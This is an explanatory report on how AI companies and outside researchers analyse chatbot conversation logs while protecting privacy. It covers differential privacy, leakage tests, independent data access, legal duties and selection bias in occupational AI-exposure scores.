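4. Another program counts the transcripts in each category and adds random noise to the totals.
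5. Google receives the noisy totals, while the transcripts stay inside.

Google publishes the code for every part that affects privacy, and a public log helps outsiders check that the code running on the servers matches it. Outsiders don't have to trust the instructions given to Gemma, because the noise added to the totals protects users whatever the model was asked. Even if an employee wrote a question designed to single out one user, they would get back only a noisy total.

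Recorder users therefore have to trust Google less than Claude users have to trust Anthropic. They still have to trust AMD's processors and hope that someone competent has inspected the code. Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known weaknesses. The guarantees also cover secrecy but not accuracy. If Gemma classifies a recorded therapy session as a business meeting, the error enters the total and nobody can check the transcript to find it.

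In June 2026, *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2026) presented its application, which sorts Recorder transcripts into set categories. Recorder is a much narrower product than a general chatbot, and sorting transcripts into set categories is easier than discovering new ones.

### Differential privacy

The noise in Google's totals provides *differential privacy*, the only protection described so far that comes with a mathematical proof. It guarantees that a published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data.

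Let D be a set of records, and let D′ be the same set with one person's records added or removed. A randomised method M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The company chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. With ε = 1, including one person's data can multiply or divide the probability of any result by at most e ≈ 2.7. Suppose a snoop thinks there is a 1% chance that a neighbour's chats about bankruptcy are in the data. The published figures can raise that estimate to at most about 2.7%, even if the snoop already knows everybody else's data.

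To satisfy the definition, a company first has to know the *sensitivity* of its count, written Δ, which is the most that one person can change the count. Δ is 1 if each person can contribute at most one conversation, and 10 if each can contribute up to ten.

The company then adds to the true count a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The probability density of a noise value z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b is the scale of the noise. One person can change the true count by at most Δ, and therefore the density of any published figure by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b). Setting b = Δ/ε makes this limit e^ε, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × b.

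For ε = 1, that is about 1.4 if each person contributes one conversation and about 14 if each can contribute up to ten. The table shows the range in which 95% of published figures would fall.

| True count | At most one conversation per person | Up to ten conversations per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,997 to 10,003 | 9,970 to 10,030 |
| 12 | 9 to 15 | −18 to 42 |

Even the larger noise adds an error of only about 0.3% to a count of 10,000, far less than the classifier's mistakes do. The same noise would make a count of 12 useless, with the published figure falling below zero about 15% of the time.

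A company could reduce the noise by keeping only one conversation from each person, but it would throw away most of heavy users' conversations. Counting the people who had any worrying conversations, instead of the conversations themselves, avoids this problem. Someone who has ten still adds only one to the count, so the smaller amount of noise is enough.

How much of a person's data the guarantee covers matters as much as ε. Google's guarantee for Recorder covers everything a user contributes, with ε = 1. OpenAI describes the guarantee for Signals as "message-level privacy", which limits what the figures reveal about any single message. A person's protection therefore weakens with each of their messages in the data. If ε were 1 for a message, it would be 10 for someone with ten messages, and in the worst case the snoop's estimate could go from 1% to over 99%. In practice the danger is far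 smaller, because the original Signals data used only about 100,000 messages a month from the many billions sent, so most users had none in the sample.

Repeated releases weaken the guarantee too, because the values of ε add up. Twelve monthly reports with ε = 1 could have a combined ε of 12 for someone who appears in all of them. To keep the total at 1, the company would have to set ε to 1/12 each month. If each person contributes one conversation, that raises the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 to 17.

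Noise is easy to add to a number but harder to add to text, which is Clio's main output. Tamkin and colleagues say this makes it difficult to give Clio a formal privacy guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Urania* that Clio's privacy depends on how well a particular model follows instructions such as "do not include any proper nouns", and a later model may follow them differently. The system they built at Google produces cluster descriptions with differential privacy.

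Urania first finds cluster centres with a version of k-means that includes noise. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that seem too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations, from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and passes the commonest ones to another model, which writes the description without seeing any conversation. That model cannot leak a user's secrets because it never receives them. The total ε is the sum of the values for the centres, the sizes and the keywords. (The guarantee also allows for a small extra probability of failure, δ, which comes from the clustering step.)

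The descriptions are less accurate as a result. Urania can describe a new kind of conversation only with keywords on its list, and when Liu and colleagues draw that list privately from the conversations, it includes only words that occur in enough of them. Noise can occasionally lift an empty cluster above the size threshold. Urania then assigns it random keywords, and the output describes conversations that never took place. Like OpenAI's message-level guarantee, Urania's covers a single record, here one conversation, rather than everything a user has typed.

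### Attempts to extract private information

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested how easily cluster descriptions can leak text from the conversations they summarise. It planted canaries, which are distinctive strings such as made-up email addresses and phone numbers, in 3,000 synthetic conversations, grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and searched the published descriptions for the canaries. When the descriptions quoted sample conversations, canaries appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

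The result is less alarming for a system such as Clio, which instructs the model to write a general description without private details, whereas Mehta chose the quoting method because he expected it to leak. Even then, only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries (about 3%) appeared in the descriptions, because each description quoted only a few conversations. But even one leak is serious if it links somebody's email address to a cluster about the side effects of anxiety medication.

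Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and had software delete anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary. No canaries got through, but he applied both measures together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. The deletion software was also written to recognise canaries, whereas real conversations contain identifying clues that follow no pattern, such as a person's city together with the date they announced a new company. The threshold also counts conversations rather than people, so a cluster of 25 conversations from one user would pass.

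The defence reduced the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32. The clusters that disappeared held only 136 of the 1,835 canaries. Mehta planted the canaries at random, so those clusters probably held about 7% of the conversations. A threshold can therefore remove a large share of the topics while keeping most of the data.

Removing names does not make a chat history anonymous. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They deleted messages in which people stated their age, gender, religion, ethnicity or family role, then had Llama 3.3, an openly available model, guess each user's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages.

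The model's guesses had F1 scores of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. F1 penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases, and its maximum is 1. The first 5% of a person's history was enough to reach most of the accuracy on country and gender. Country may have been easier to guess because the filter, which removed statements about the user, seems to have left ordinary place names in the text.

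The model's mistakes followed a pattern that the average scores don't show. It treated technical topics as a sign of being male and fluent English as a sign of being American. It classified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as living elsewhere, often in the United States or Britain, and it correctly identified none of the users aged 45 or over. A study of how different groups use AI would put many people in the wrong group if it relied on such guesses. It could find, for example, that women rarely ask programming questions simply because the model had classified the women who do as men.

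Zaman and Garimella's experiment matters for the company that holds the chat records and for anyone who releases "anonymised" logs. It is not an attack on Clio, Signals or Recorder, because none of them publishes chat histories. It also points to a risk in linking all of one person's conversations, which researchers of long-term effects want to do.

### What the protections hide

Thresholds make new and rare harms especially hard to find. The invented chatbot severely harms one user in 100,000, so a sample of a million conversations, each from a different user, should include about ten of the people harmed. A threshold of 100 users would remove a cluster of their conversations even if k-means grouped them perfectly. If cases doubled every month, the cluster would first appear four months later, when it had 160 users and the harm had spread to 16 times as many people.

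More likely, the ten conversations would never form a cluster of their own. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so a released cluster can combine quite different activities. One cluster in the Clio paper covers dreams, consciousness and altered states. Ten conversations in which a chatbot was reinforcing a delusion could easily end up in a similar cluster, among hundreds from people with a harmless interest in dreams.

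Researchers can avoid clustering by having the model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether the user seems to hold a delusion that the chatbot encourages. Adding random noise to the count may then be less damaging than withholding counts below a threshold. With ε = 1 and each person counted at most once, a true total of ten would usually be published as a number between seven and thirteen, whereas a threshold of 100 would suppress it. But researchers have to suspect a harm before they can write a question about it, and noise works badly in an open-ended search through thousands of possible harms. Among 10,000 categories with no cases, about five would have a published count of seven or more by chance.

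Anthropic's safety staff use a version of Clio without thresholds, so they can look for small clusters and see rare patterns that the public data leave out. The company decides whether to disclose these patterns. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

These systems usually analyse conversations or messages one at a time, so they also miss harm that shows up only across one person's conversations. For example, two people might each ask a chatbot to make five personal decisions for them in January. In June, one might ask for nine and the other for one. The total is ten in both months and each conversation looks like the others, so the published data would not show that one of them now decides very little alone. The study of disempowerment by Sharma and colleagues used Clio, so it also could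 rate conversations but not follow the people who had them.

OpenAI's ten-message window creates the same difficulty within a conversation. A user's belief that they have made a great scientific discovery might grow over 300 messages, with the chatbot agreeing a little more each time. A classifier that processes only eleven messages at once may not flag any part of the conversation. Clio summarises whole conversations, but its summaries leave things out most often when the conversations are long.

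Differential privacy allows researchers to measure how individual people change. A program inside a sealed environment could compare each user's January and June conversations and add one to a total if the user handed many more decisions to the AI in June. Each person would change the total by at most one, so a single report would need only the smaller amount of noise. But the company would have to keep conversations linked to users for months. OpenAI has followed new accounts over time to count their messages, so such links are feasible, but comparing what people said is more intrusive than counting their messages. Anthropic's current privacy analysis relies partly on drawing a new random sample for each study, and the company says it would have to reconsider that analysis if it supported research that followed people over time.

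The last drawback is that a poorly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the originals. Anthropic (2026) reports this from a pilot in which outside researchers used the tool. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked well there worked badly on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

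Questions about harm are especially easy to get wrong. If a researcher asks Claude to name the biggest problem in each conversation and doesn't let it answer that there was none, Claude will name a problem every time, and the results will suggest that something went wrong in every conversation. Anthropic's standard instructions for describing clusters add to this tendency because they favour descriptions that make harmful behaviour clear. As a result, ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic withdrew one set of answers from the pilot because it strongly suspected that a misphrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

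The published accuracy figures cover only questions about the topic of a conversation. Anthropic did not test the tool's judgements of how Claude behaved or how users felt, and it advises researchers not to cite the topic figures as evidence that those judgements are accurate. Cluster sizes are also unstable, since two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends using multiple-choice questions with a "nothing notable" option to estimate how common something is, and using clusters only to explore what each answer contains.

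## Independent access to usage data

Almost everything known about how people use Claude and ChatGPT comes from the companies that sell them. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on the companies' reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

A study can be independent in several ways, depending on who picks the question, holds the conversations, runs the analysis, can block publication, or can check the result. Suppose a university asks a chatbot company how often users ask about doses of medicine, and the company promises not to interfere with the paper. The company runs a classifier that misses most questions written in Spanish. The university chose the question and is free to publish, but it will publish a wrong number because it has no way to check the result.

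The table compares an ordinary company report with two alternatives: a pilot in which Anthropic ran studies for outside researchers, and collections of chats that users have made public or donated.

| | Company report | Anthropic's pilot | Public and donated chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the question | Company | Outside researchers | Outside researchers |
| Holds the conversations | Company | Company | Outside researchers, sometimes everyone |
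| Runs the analysis | Company | Company | Outside researchers |
| Can block publication | Company | Company, on limited grounds | No AI company |
| Can check the labels against the text | Company, within its privacy rules | Nobody outside the company | Anyone who has the chats |

Even if every figure that AI providers publish is correct, it matters which questions they choose to answer. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares its own results with those of company reports, notes that the providers do not estimate how much of their traffic is political. An auditor could confirm every number in those reports without learning how large that share is.

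### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic worked with the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude app, and METR studied Claude Code. All the conversations came from consumer plans, so the pilot did not cover business accounts.

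Anthropic believes this was the first time that outsiders "have run public independent studies" on an AI company's own usage data. The word "run" overstates the researchers' role, because they wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, but Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers and gave them categories and totals. The Stanford study, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), used 17 such sets of answers on 249,834 conversations, with topics ranging from the stakes of the task to the user's politeness.

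The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The partners could otherwise publish any findings, including ones that embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to the drafts and says they concerned descriptions of its method. A company could use a right to review accuracy to contest unwelcome conclusions, but there is no published evidence that Anthropic did so in the pilot.

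Anthropic had more influence before the partners started writing. It chose groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis, and made the final decision on which results to share. Its staff read every cluster description before sharing the results. According to Anthropic, they altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters they reviewed in each study, covering between 3.0% and 4.3% of conversations. They redacted details of how users had got around Claude's safeguards but kept most descriptions of what people were trying to do. The Oxford percentages also exclude the set of answers that Anthropic withdrew entirely.

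Losing 4% of conversations hardly matters for a study of politeness, but it could remove most of the evidence from a study of how people defeat safeguards. Anthropic told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why, so they at least know where the gaps are.

The partners also had fewer chances to correct their mistakes than Anthropic's staff normally have. Its researchers revise a question many times over several weeks. The partners would have needed a new privacy review for each set of results, so they tested their questions on WildChat instead, which proved an unreliable guide to Claude's traffic. A researcher who had the transcripts could have opened a strange-looking category, read 20 conversations and rewritten the question the same afternoon.

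This limits what the early findings can support. The Stanford lab found that over half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such work themselves. But even a polite email to a landlord affects someone else, so the figure depends on how Claude classified borderline cases, which the lab could not read. The lab also found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim.

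In the Oxford group's preliminary results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Claude's warmth might improve users' moods, or users who are already cheerful might elicit warmer replies. The correlation could also come from the measurement method, because one model rated both sides of the conversation. If a friendly transcript leads that model to rate everyone in it as friendly, the two ratings will move together whatever the user felt.

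METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. It compares the time a task took with Claude's estimate of how long the task would have taken without AI. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from a previous study of developers and found that the two were correlated. This is a useful outside check, but correlated estimates can still be inaccurate. For example, if three tasks would take one, two and three hours without AI and Claude estimates two, four and six, the correlation is perfect but every estimate of time saved is far too high.

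Before releasing the results publicly, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to see whether it could identify users. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, and could ask for more credits. It could use anything a determined member of the public might find, such as news archives and social media. The lab did not identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording.

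The audit is good evidence that these particular tables are safe to publish. It did not cover how Anthropic stores conversations or what its staff do with them. Anthropic also defined what counted as a successful attack. Its definition is sensible on one important point, because it does not count an unflattering finding as a privacy breach. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster showing that many users want advice on cheating on their partners.

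In response to the audit, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. That will make identification harder but also hide more of the rare harms. The company found the pilot slow and expensive to run. When it reported the results in August 2026, it had not decided how far it could expand the pilot.

### Conversations that users give away

Researchers don't need a company's permission if they get chats from users. *WildChat*, the best-known collection, comes from a site where its creators offered free access to ChatGPT models. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) quotes the site's consent pop-up: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." The original release has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). A later public release runs to July 2025.

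Anyone can download WildChat, test a classifier on it and read the cases the classifier got wrong. Researchers can also study what companies leave out of their reports. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that recent company reports never mention erotic content, although journalists and researchers have documented a lot of it. The companies may have put it in a broader category, such as content creation, but readers of the reports cannot tell.

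Public data can also have omissions, however. The later release is called WildChat-4.8M, but the version that Somerstep and colleagues used for their economic index contains 3,199,860 conversations, all classed as non-toxic. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* used the original release and excluded conversations tagged as explicit or adversarial. Both choices are reasonable for studying ordinary use, but anyone studying abuse would need the excluded conversations.

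WildChat also attracted people who wanted a free chatbot and didn't mind strangers reading what they typed. People with sensitive questions, such as about a lump or a violent husband, had good reason to avoid it. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which relies on WildChat, warns that it may over-represent certain users and uses.

*ShareChat* (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from links that users had made public on five platforms. Unlike most earlier collections, it keeps details such as the web pages a chatbot cited, which helps researchers study whether people rely on sources. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined a language-filtered release of the dataset with 129,584 conversations, of which 94,086 came from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude. People presumably share chats that are funny, impressive or useful to others, so embarrassing and boring chats will be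 scarce. Some users may also have meant to send a link to a friend, without expecting the chat to end up in a research dataset.

Researchers who collect a person's whole history avoid some of this, because the participant does not pick out the best chats. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 people in the United States. These participants, whom the company Measure Protocol recruited and paid, sent over 1.1 million prompts between July and October 2025, or about 420 each. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed nearly 135,000 conversations going back to January 2023. Such long histories let researchers follow the same people over time, which Anthropic's pilot did not do.

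Access to the text also lets researchers check how reliable the labels are. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, two people labelled a sample by hand and a third settled disagreements. The people agreed with each other 84% of the time on average, and the model's labels were right 77% of the time. Some conversations were too long for the model to process, which matters little for most purposes but is a serious loss for anyone studying people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

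Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is the largest donated collection among these studies. A panel of 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, and the published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults. Health was the most common subject, at about one conversation in ten. Visitors to the site can query published totals but cannot see any conversations. Although Rutgers is independent of OpenAI, readers cannot check its labels against the conversations, much as they cannot check OpenAI's own figures.

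The panel offers some corroboration of Anthropic's finding that requests for sleep advice peak at about 5 a.m. Its share of health questions peaks at around 5 and 6 a.m. The two analyses used different products, users and classifiers, so a mistake in one is unlikely to have caused the same pattern in the other.

Researchers can also use the panel to test a company's explanation. Anthropic attributed part of the fall in coursework between November 2025 and February 2026 to student holidays. In the Rutgers data, questions about schoolwork fell by half over the winter break, so holidays can plausibly have an effect that large. But most American students are back in class by early February, when Anthropic took its second sample, so holidays in other countries or a change in who used Claude would have to explain much of the drop.

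Data donation is weakest where researchers most want evidence of harm. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable people, started with 553 donated transcripts, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from Replika. It kept 145 after excluding very short chats and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. Users had chosen what to share, and someone in crisis is unlikely to volunteer the transcript. These chats show how a companion chatbot can respond to a distressed user, but not how often it responds that way.

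Independent researchers can also choose categories that suit the people they study. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, first used Anthropic's and OpenAI's categories so that its figures would be comparable. Personal use dominated in all four countries, and coursework was about as common as work. When the researchers derived categories from each country's chats, they found uses that OpenAI's categories had grouped under generic ones, including religious questions and ways of earning money online.

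### The AI Observatory

In August 2026, researchers from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other institutions launched the AI Observatory, a public platform that pools seven existing datasets. Guo reports that it contains 24,521 conversations between 5,000 people and 52 models from 2023 to 2025, all collected with users' consent.

The Observatory's team found that a filter like the one Anthropic had used in its Economic Index would discard about half of these conversations because they were not about work. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic openly described the filter in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), explaining that the company took about a million conversations and kept only those "that are actually about work". But the same article reported that 37.2% of queries to Claude were in computer and mathematical fields, which reads like a share of all queries.

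If 500 of 1,000 conversations are about work and 186 of those are about computing, then computing makes up 37.2% of work conversations but 18.6% of all conversations. The true figure for Claude could be quite different, because the Observatory measured the filter's effect on its own collection and many of Claude's users are programmers. Anthropic's later editions also count personal use, so the criticism applies mainly to the first edition and to anyone who cites it as describing all use.

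Keeping only work-related conversations makes sense for an index of economic activity, but it is a bad starting point for studying dependence or delusion because it removes the conversations about loneliness, illness and family.

According to Guo, the Observatory also found that usage differs between models, even those from the same company, and that company reports tended to miss these differences. Shayne Longpre, who led the project with Reuel, told Guo that no single company report "tells the whole story". The Observatory's account is also incomplete, because it averages fewer than 500 conversations per model and the people in its seven datasets were recruited in different ways. A difference between users of two models could be a difference between people who answered an advert and people who posted a link. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* had the same problem with only two collections,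 because comparing them could not separate the effects of geography, model version and method of collection.

The Observatory is also limited by its size. With 5,000 users, it can reveal something common that a company's categories obscure, but it has almost no chance of finding a harm that affects one user in 100,000.

The critics are right that outsiders cannot corroborate most company figures, and the companies are right that public chats are a poor substitute for the raw logs, as the pilot's trouble with WildChat showed. Opening those logs to everyone would let outsiders check the figures, but it would expose people who never agreed to it, including the spouses, patients and colleagues whom users write about. Zaman and Garimella's experiment showed how much a model can infer from a chat history even after the obvious personal statements have been removed.

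Some forms of access fall between open logs and company totals. For instance, users who donate their conversations to a research panel could consent to a comparison in which the company classifies those conversations with its usual system and researchers classify their own copies. If the company counted 3% of the panel's chats as emotional support and the researchers counted 9%, the company's public figure would need explaining. This comparison would test the labels without exposing anyone who had not volunteered, though it would not show whether the panel resembles other users.

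### Proposals and legal duties

Marsh (2026) proposes a public source of data on what people ask chatbots, modelled on Google's tool for tracking interest in search terms, in *We Need Google Trends for AI*. Many researchers already audit chatbots by sending them test questions and grading the answers. Marsh argues that these audits mean little unless researchers also know what real people ask. A question that gets a dangerous answer 1% of the time leads to 50,000 dangerous answers if people ask it five million times, and none if nobody asks it. A trends tool would show how often people ask a question, but not whether they act on the answers.

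In *Grounding AI Policy*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a US advocacy group, recommended that companies share usage data with researchers. It acknowledged that people tell chatbots things they want to keep private, that companies may not want to reveal unsavoury uses of their products, and that competitors could use leaked outputs to build a cheaper copy of a model. CDT considered these problems manageable and proposed ways of sharing data that would protect users and corporate security, though its recommendations, like Marsh's, are not binding.

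Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right of access to data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which requires at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for these services' non-public data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health or elections, or the measures companies take against those risks.

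A company can ask the regulator to amend a request if the company lacks the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. Anthropic made the equivalent decision itself in its pilot.

Legislators wrote the EU's Digital Services Act with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind, which makes it difficult to apply to chatbots. Even when a chatbot passes 45 million EU users, the Act's rules for very large services apply only after the European Commission designates it, and most of the duties start four months later. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. A designation limited to search might still leave out a conversation about loneliness in which ChatGPT never searched the web.

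California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, imposes a much narrower duty. It covers operators of "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts, among other things, bots used only for customer service. Since 1 January 2026, operators have had to maintain a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and publish its details. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year, and describe their safeguards. The office will publish the data, which must not identify users.

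The law gives researchers no access to conversations, and a count of referrals is hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts once during the year. The first detects 90% of them and reports 9,000 referrals, while the second detects 10% and reports 1,000. The second company would look safer in the published figures, even though it missed 9,000 people.

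## Whose use the logs represent

Better access would let outsiders check what the logs contain, but the logs would still cover only the people who use the product. A bigger sample doesn't fix this. If programmers make up 4% of a country's workers but 30% of one chatbot's users, a researcher who estimates their share of the workforce from 10,000 of those users will get about 30%, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. A million users will still give about 30%, with a margin of 0.09. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen workers would give about 4%, plus or minus 1.2 percentage points.

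The margin of error covers only random sampling error. More data from the same selected group of users reduces that error but not the selection bias, so an estimate from a million users is as biased as one from 10,000, even though its margin of error is a tenth as wide.

Economists use chat logs to score how exposed each occupation is to AI, and then use those scores to study jobs and pay. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) tested how much the results depend on whose chats go into the score. Occupational rankings from different editions of Anthropic's data agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98, but no platform's ranking had a correlation above 0.33 with the number of people employed in each occupation. Repeated samples from one product can therefore be consistent with each other without being representative of the workforce.

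### The representation ratio

Yin and Ogut measure the mismatch with a *representation ratio* (ψ), an occupation's share of a platform's conversations divided by its share of employment. A ratio of 1 means the occupation is as common on the platform as in the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32.3% of consumer Claude conversations and 3.4% of US employment, so their ratio is 32.3 / 3.4 = 9.5. For food preparation and serving, it is 0.7 / 8.8 = 0.08. The table uses Claude data from February 2026.

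| Occupational group | Share of US employment | Share of consumer chats | Ratio | Share of enterprise (API) use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 9.5 | 51.7% | 15.2 |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 7.4 | 5.2% | 3.7 |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 3.1% | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 17.6% | 1.5 |
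| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

The ratio is less reliable than it looks because the conversation shares come from matching chats to job tasks, and the person typing may not have that job. A ratio of 9.5 therefore reflects both programmers' heavy use of Claude and other people's use of it for programming.

### How selection gets into an exposure score

Yin and Ogut write the score that a platform's logs give to an occupation as

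score = ψE + η + u.

E is the occupation's true exposure, meaning the share of its work for which AI could replace or assist people. The term η (eta) is the error that arises if the platform's users do an unusual mix of tasks for their occupation, and u is random noise. Even with η and u at zero, the score can be badly misleading, as three invented occupations show:

| Occupation | True exposure | Representation ratio | Score from the logs |
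|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 0.8 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Clerks | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Cooks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The clerks are nearly as exposed as the programmers, but their score from the logs is much closer to the cooks'. If AI had eliminated 8% of programmers' jobs, 6% of clerks' and 1% of cooks', an economist using the true exposures would find that job losses rose by 2.9 percentage points with each one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. An economist using the scores from the logs would find a rise of 2.2 points.

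In general, if β is the true effect of exposure, the estimate settles at

βλκ / (λ²κ + 1)

as the data grow. Here λ is how much the score rises on average for each unit of true exposure, and κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of whatever else is in the score. Ordinary random error has λ = 1, so it can only pull an estimate towards zero. Selection can give λ other values. When κ is very large, the estimate is close to β/λ, which is half the true effect if λ is 2 and twice the true effect if λ is 0.5.

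### Ten inputs in one regression

To see how much this matters, Yin and Ogut ran the same difference-in-differences regression ten times, changing only the exposure score. They used 13.1 million records from 2015 to 2024 from the American Community Survey, a government household survey. The regression tests whether employment in more exposed occupations fell relative to employment in less exposed ones after 2022.

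Some scores are each occupation's share of Claude conversations. Others are the applicability scores from Microsoft's Copilot study, or versions of a composite, by Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic, that combines Claude data with ratings of what AI could do. The table shows the estimated change in the employment rate, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each score.

| Exposure score | Change in employment |
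|---|---|
| Claude consumer chats, December 2024 | −0.116 |
| Claude consumer chats, August 2025 | −0.163 |
| Claude consumer chats, February 2026 | −0.222 |
| Claude enterprise use, August 2025 | −0.144 |
| Claude enterprise use, February 2026 | −0.152 |
| Copilot | −0.191 |
| Composite | −0.139 |
| Composite with February 2026 chats | −0.155 |
| Copilot, reweighted to the workforce | −0.110 |
| Composite, reweighted to the workforce | −0.010 |

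The largest of the first eight estimates is 1.9 times the smallest, and both come from the Claude chat app, 14 months apart. Yin and Ogut give 1.9 as the ratio across all ten estimates, but that figure leaves out the two reweighted scores. With those included, the largest estimate is about 22 times the smallest.

Some of the variation may be due to chance. A test of whether the ten employment estimates differ by more than sampling error fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, although the same test found clear differences for wages and labour force participation. The sample also varied, from 8.6 million to 12.3 million records, because the scores cover different sets of occupations.

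None of the ten is a good estimate of AI's effect on employment. With six of the scores, more and less exposed occupations already had different employment trends before 2022. Yin and Ogut use the regression to diagnose the scores, and the most striking result for that purpose is in their appendix. When they left out the pandemic years 2020 and 2021, the composite's estimate shrank to −0.003, while the one from the February 2026 chats was still −0.162. An economist's choice between these two scores would therefore determine whether they concluded that AI had affected employment.

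Yin and Ogut's best-known finding is that consumer and enterprise data from the same company give opposite signs. They rebuilt the composite separately from each channel at three dates. The consumer versions gave −0.087, −0.098 and −0.076, and the enterprise versions gave +0.015, +0.041 and +0.055. Both channels use Claude models and the same classifier, so Yin and Ogut attribute the reversal to the difference in users.

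There are reasons to doubt the reversal. None of the enterprise estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. Without 2020 and 2021, all three consumer estimates turn positive and two of the enterprise ones turn negative. The enterprise shares also give negative estimates when they enter the regression directly, as in the table above. The channels also differ in more than their users, since much API traffic comes from software that runs unattended. Still, the results show that a researcher who tries only one channel could report a sign that depends on that choice.

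### Reweighting and bounds

Because ψ is known, a researcher can divide each occupation's score by its ψ. For the invented programmers, 7.2 / 9 gives back the true 0.8, and for the clerks, 0.48 / 0.8 gives 0.6. When Yin and Ogut did this with the real scores, the composite's estimate shrank by 93%, from −0.139 to −0.010, and Copilot's by 42%, from −0.191 to −0.110. They had expected Copilot's estimate to shrink less because its users resemble the workforce more closely. The results matched that prediction, but the comparison covers only two cases.

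Reweighting corrects for which occupations use the platform but not for η, the effect of which tasks their members bring to it. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the two composite estimates as bounds on the true effect, a fall of between 0.01 and 0.14 percentage points. These bounds hold only if both kinds of selection push the estimate in the same direction. That is plausible if early users come from the occupations where AI helps most and also use it for the tasks where it helps most. The assumption would fail if, for example, clerks mainly used Claude to polish emails and did their most exposed work with other software. Checking it requires data on how a representative group of workers divide their time between tasks.

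Dividing by ψ also assumes that an occupation's score rises in proportion to its presence on the platform, which isn't true of every score. Once an activity is common enough to pass the Copilot study's cut-off, doubling the number of chats about it leaves an occupation's score unchanged, so dividing by ψ would correct for an increase that didn't happen. A score that is just an occupation's share of conversations does rise in proportion, but dividing it by ψ leaves only the occupation's share of employment, which contains no information about AI.

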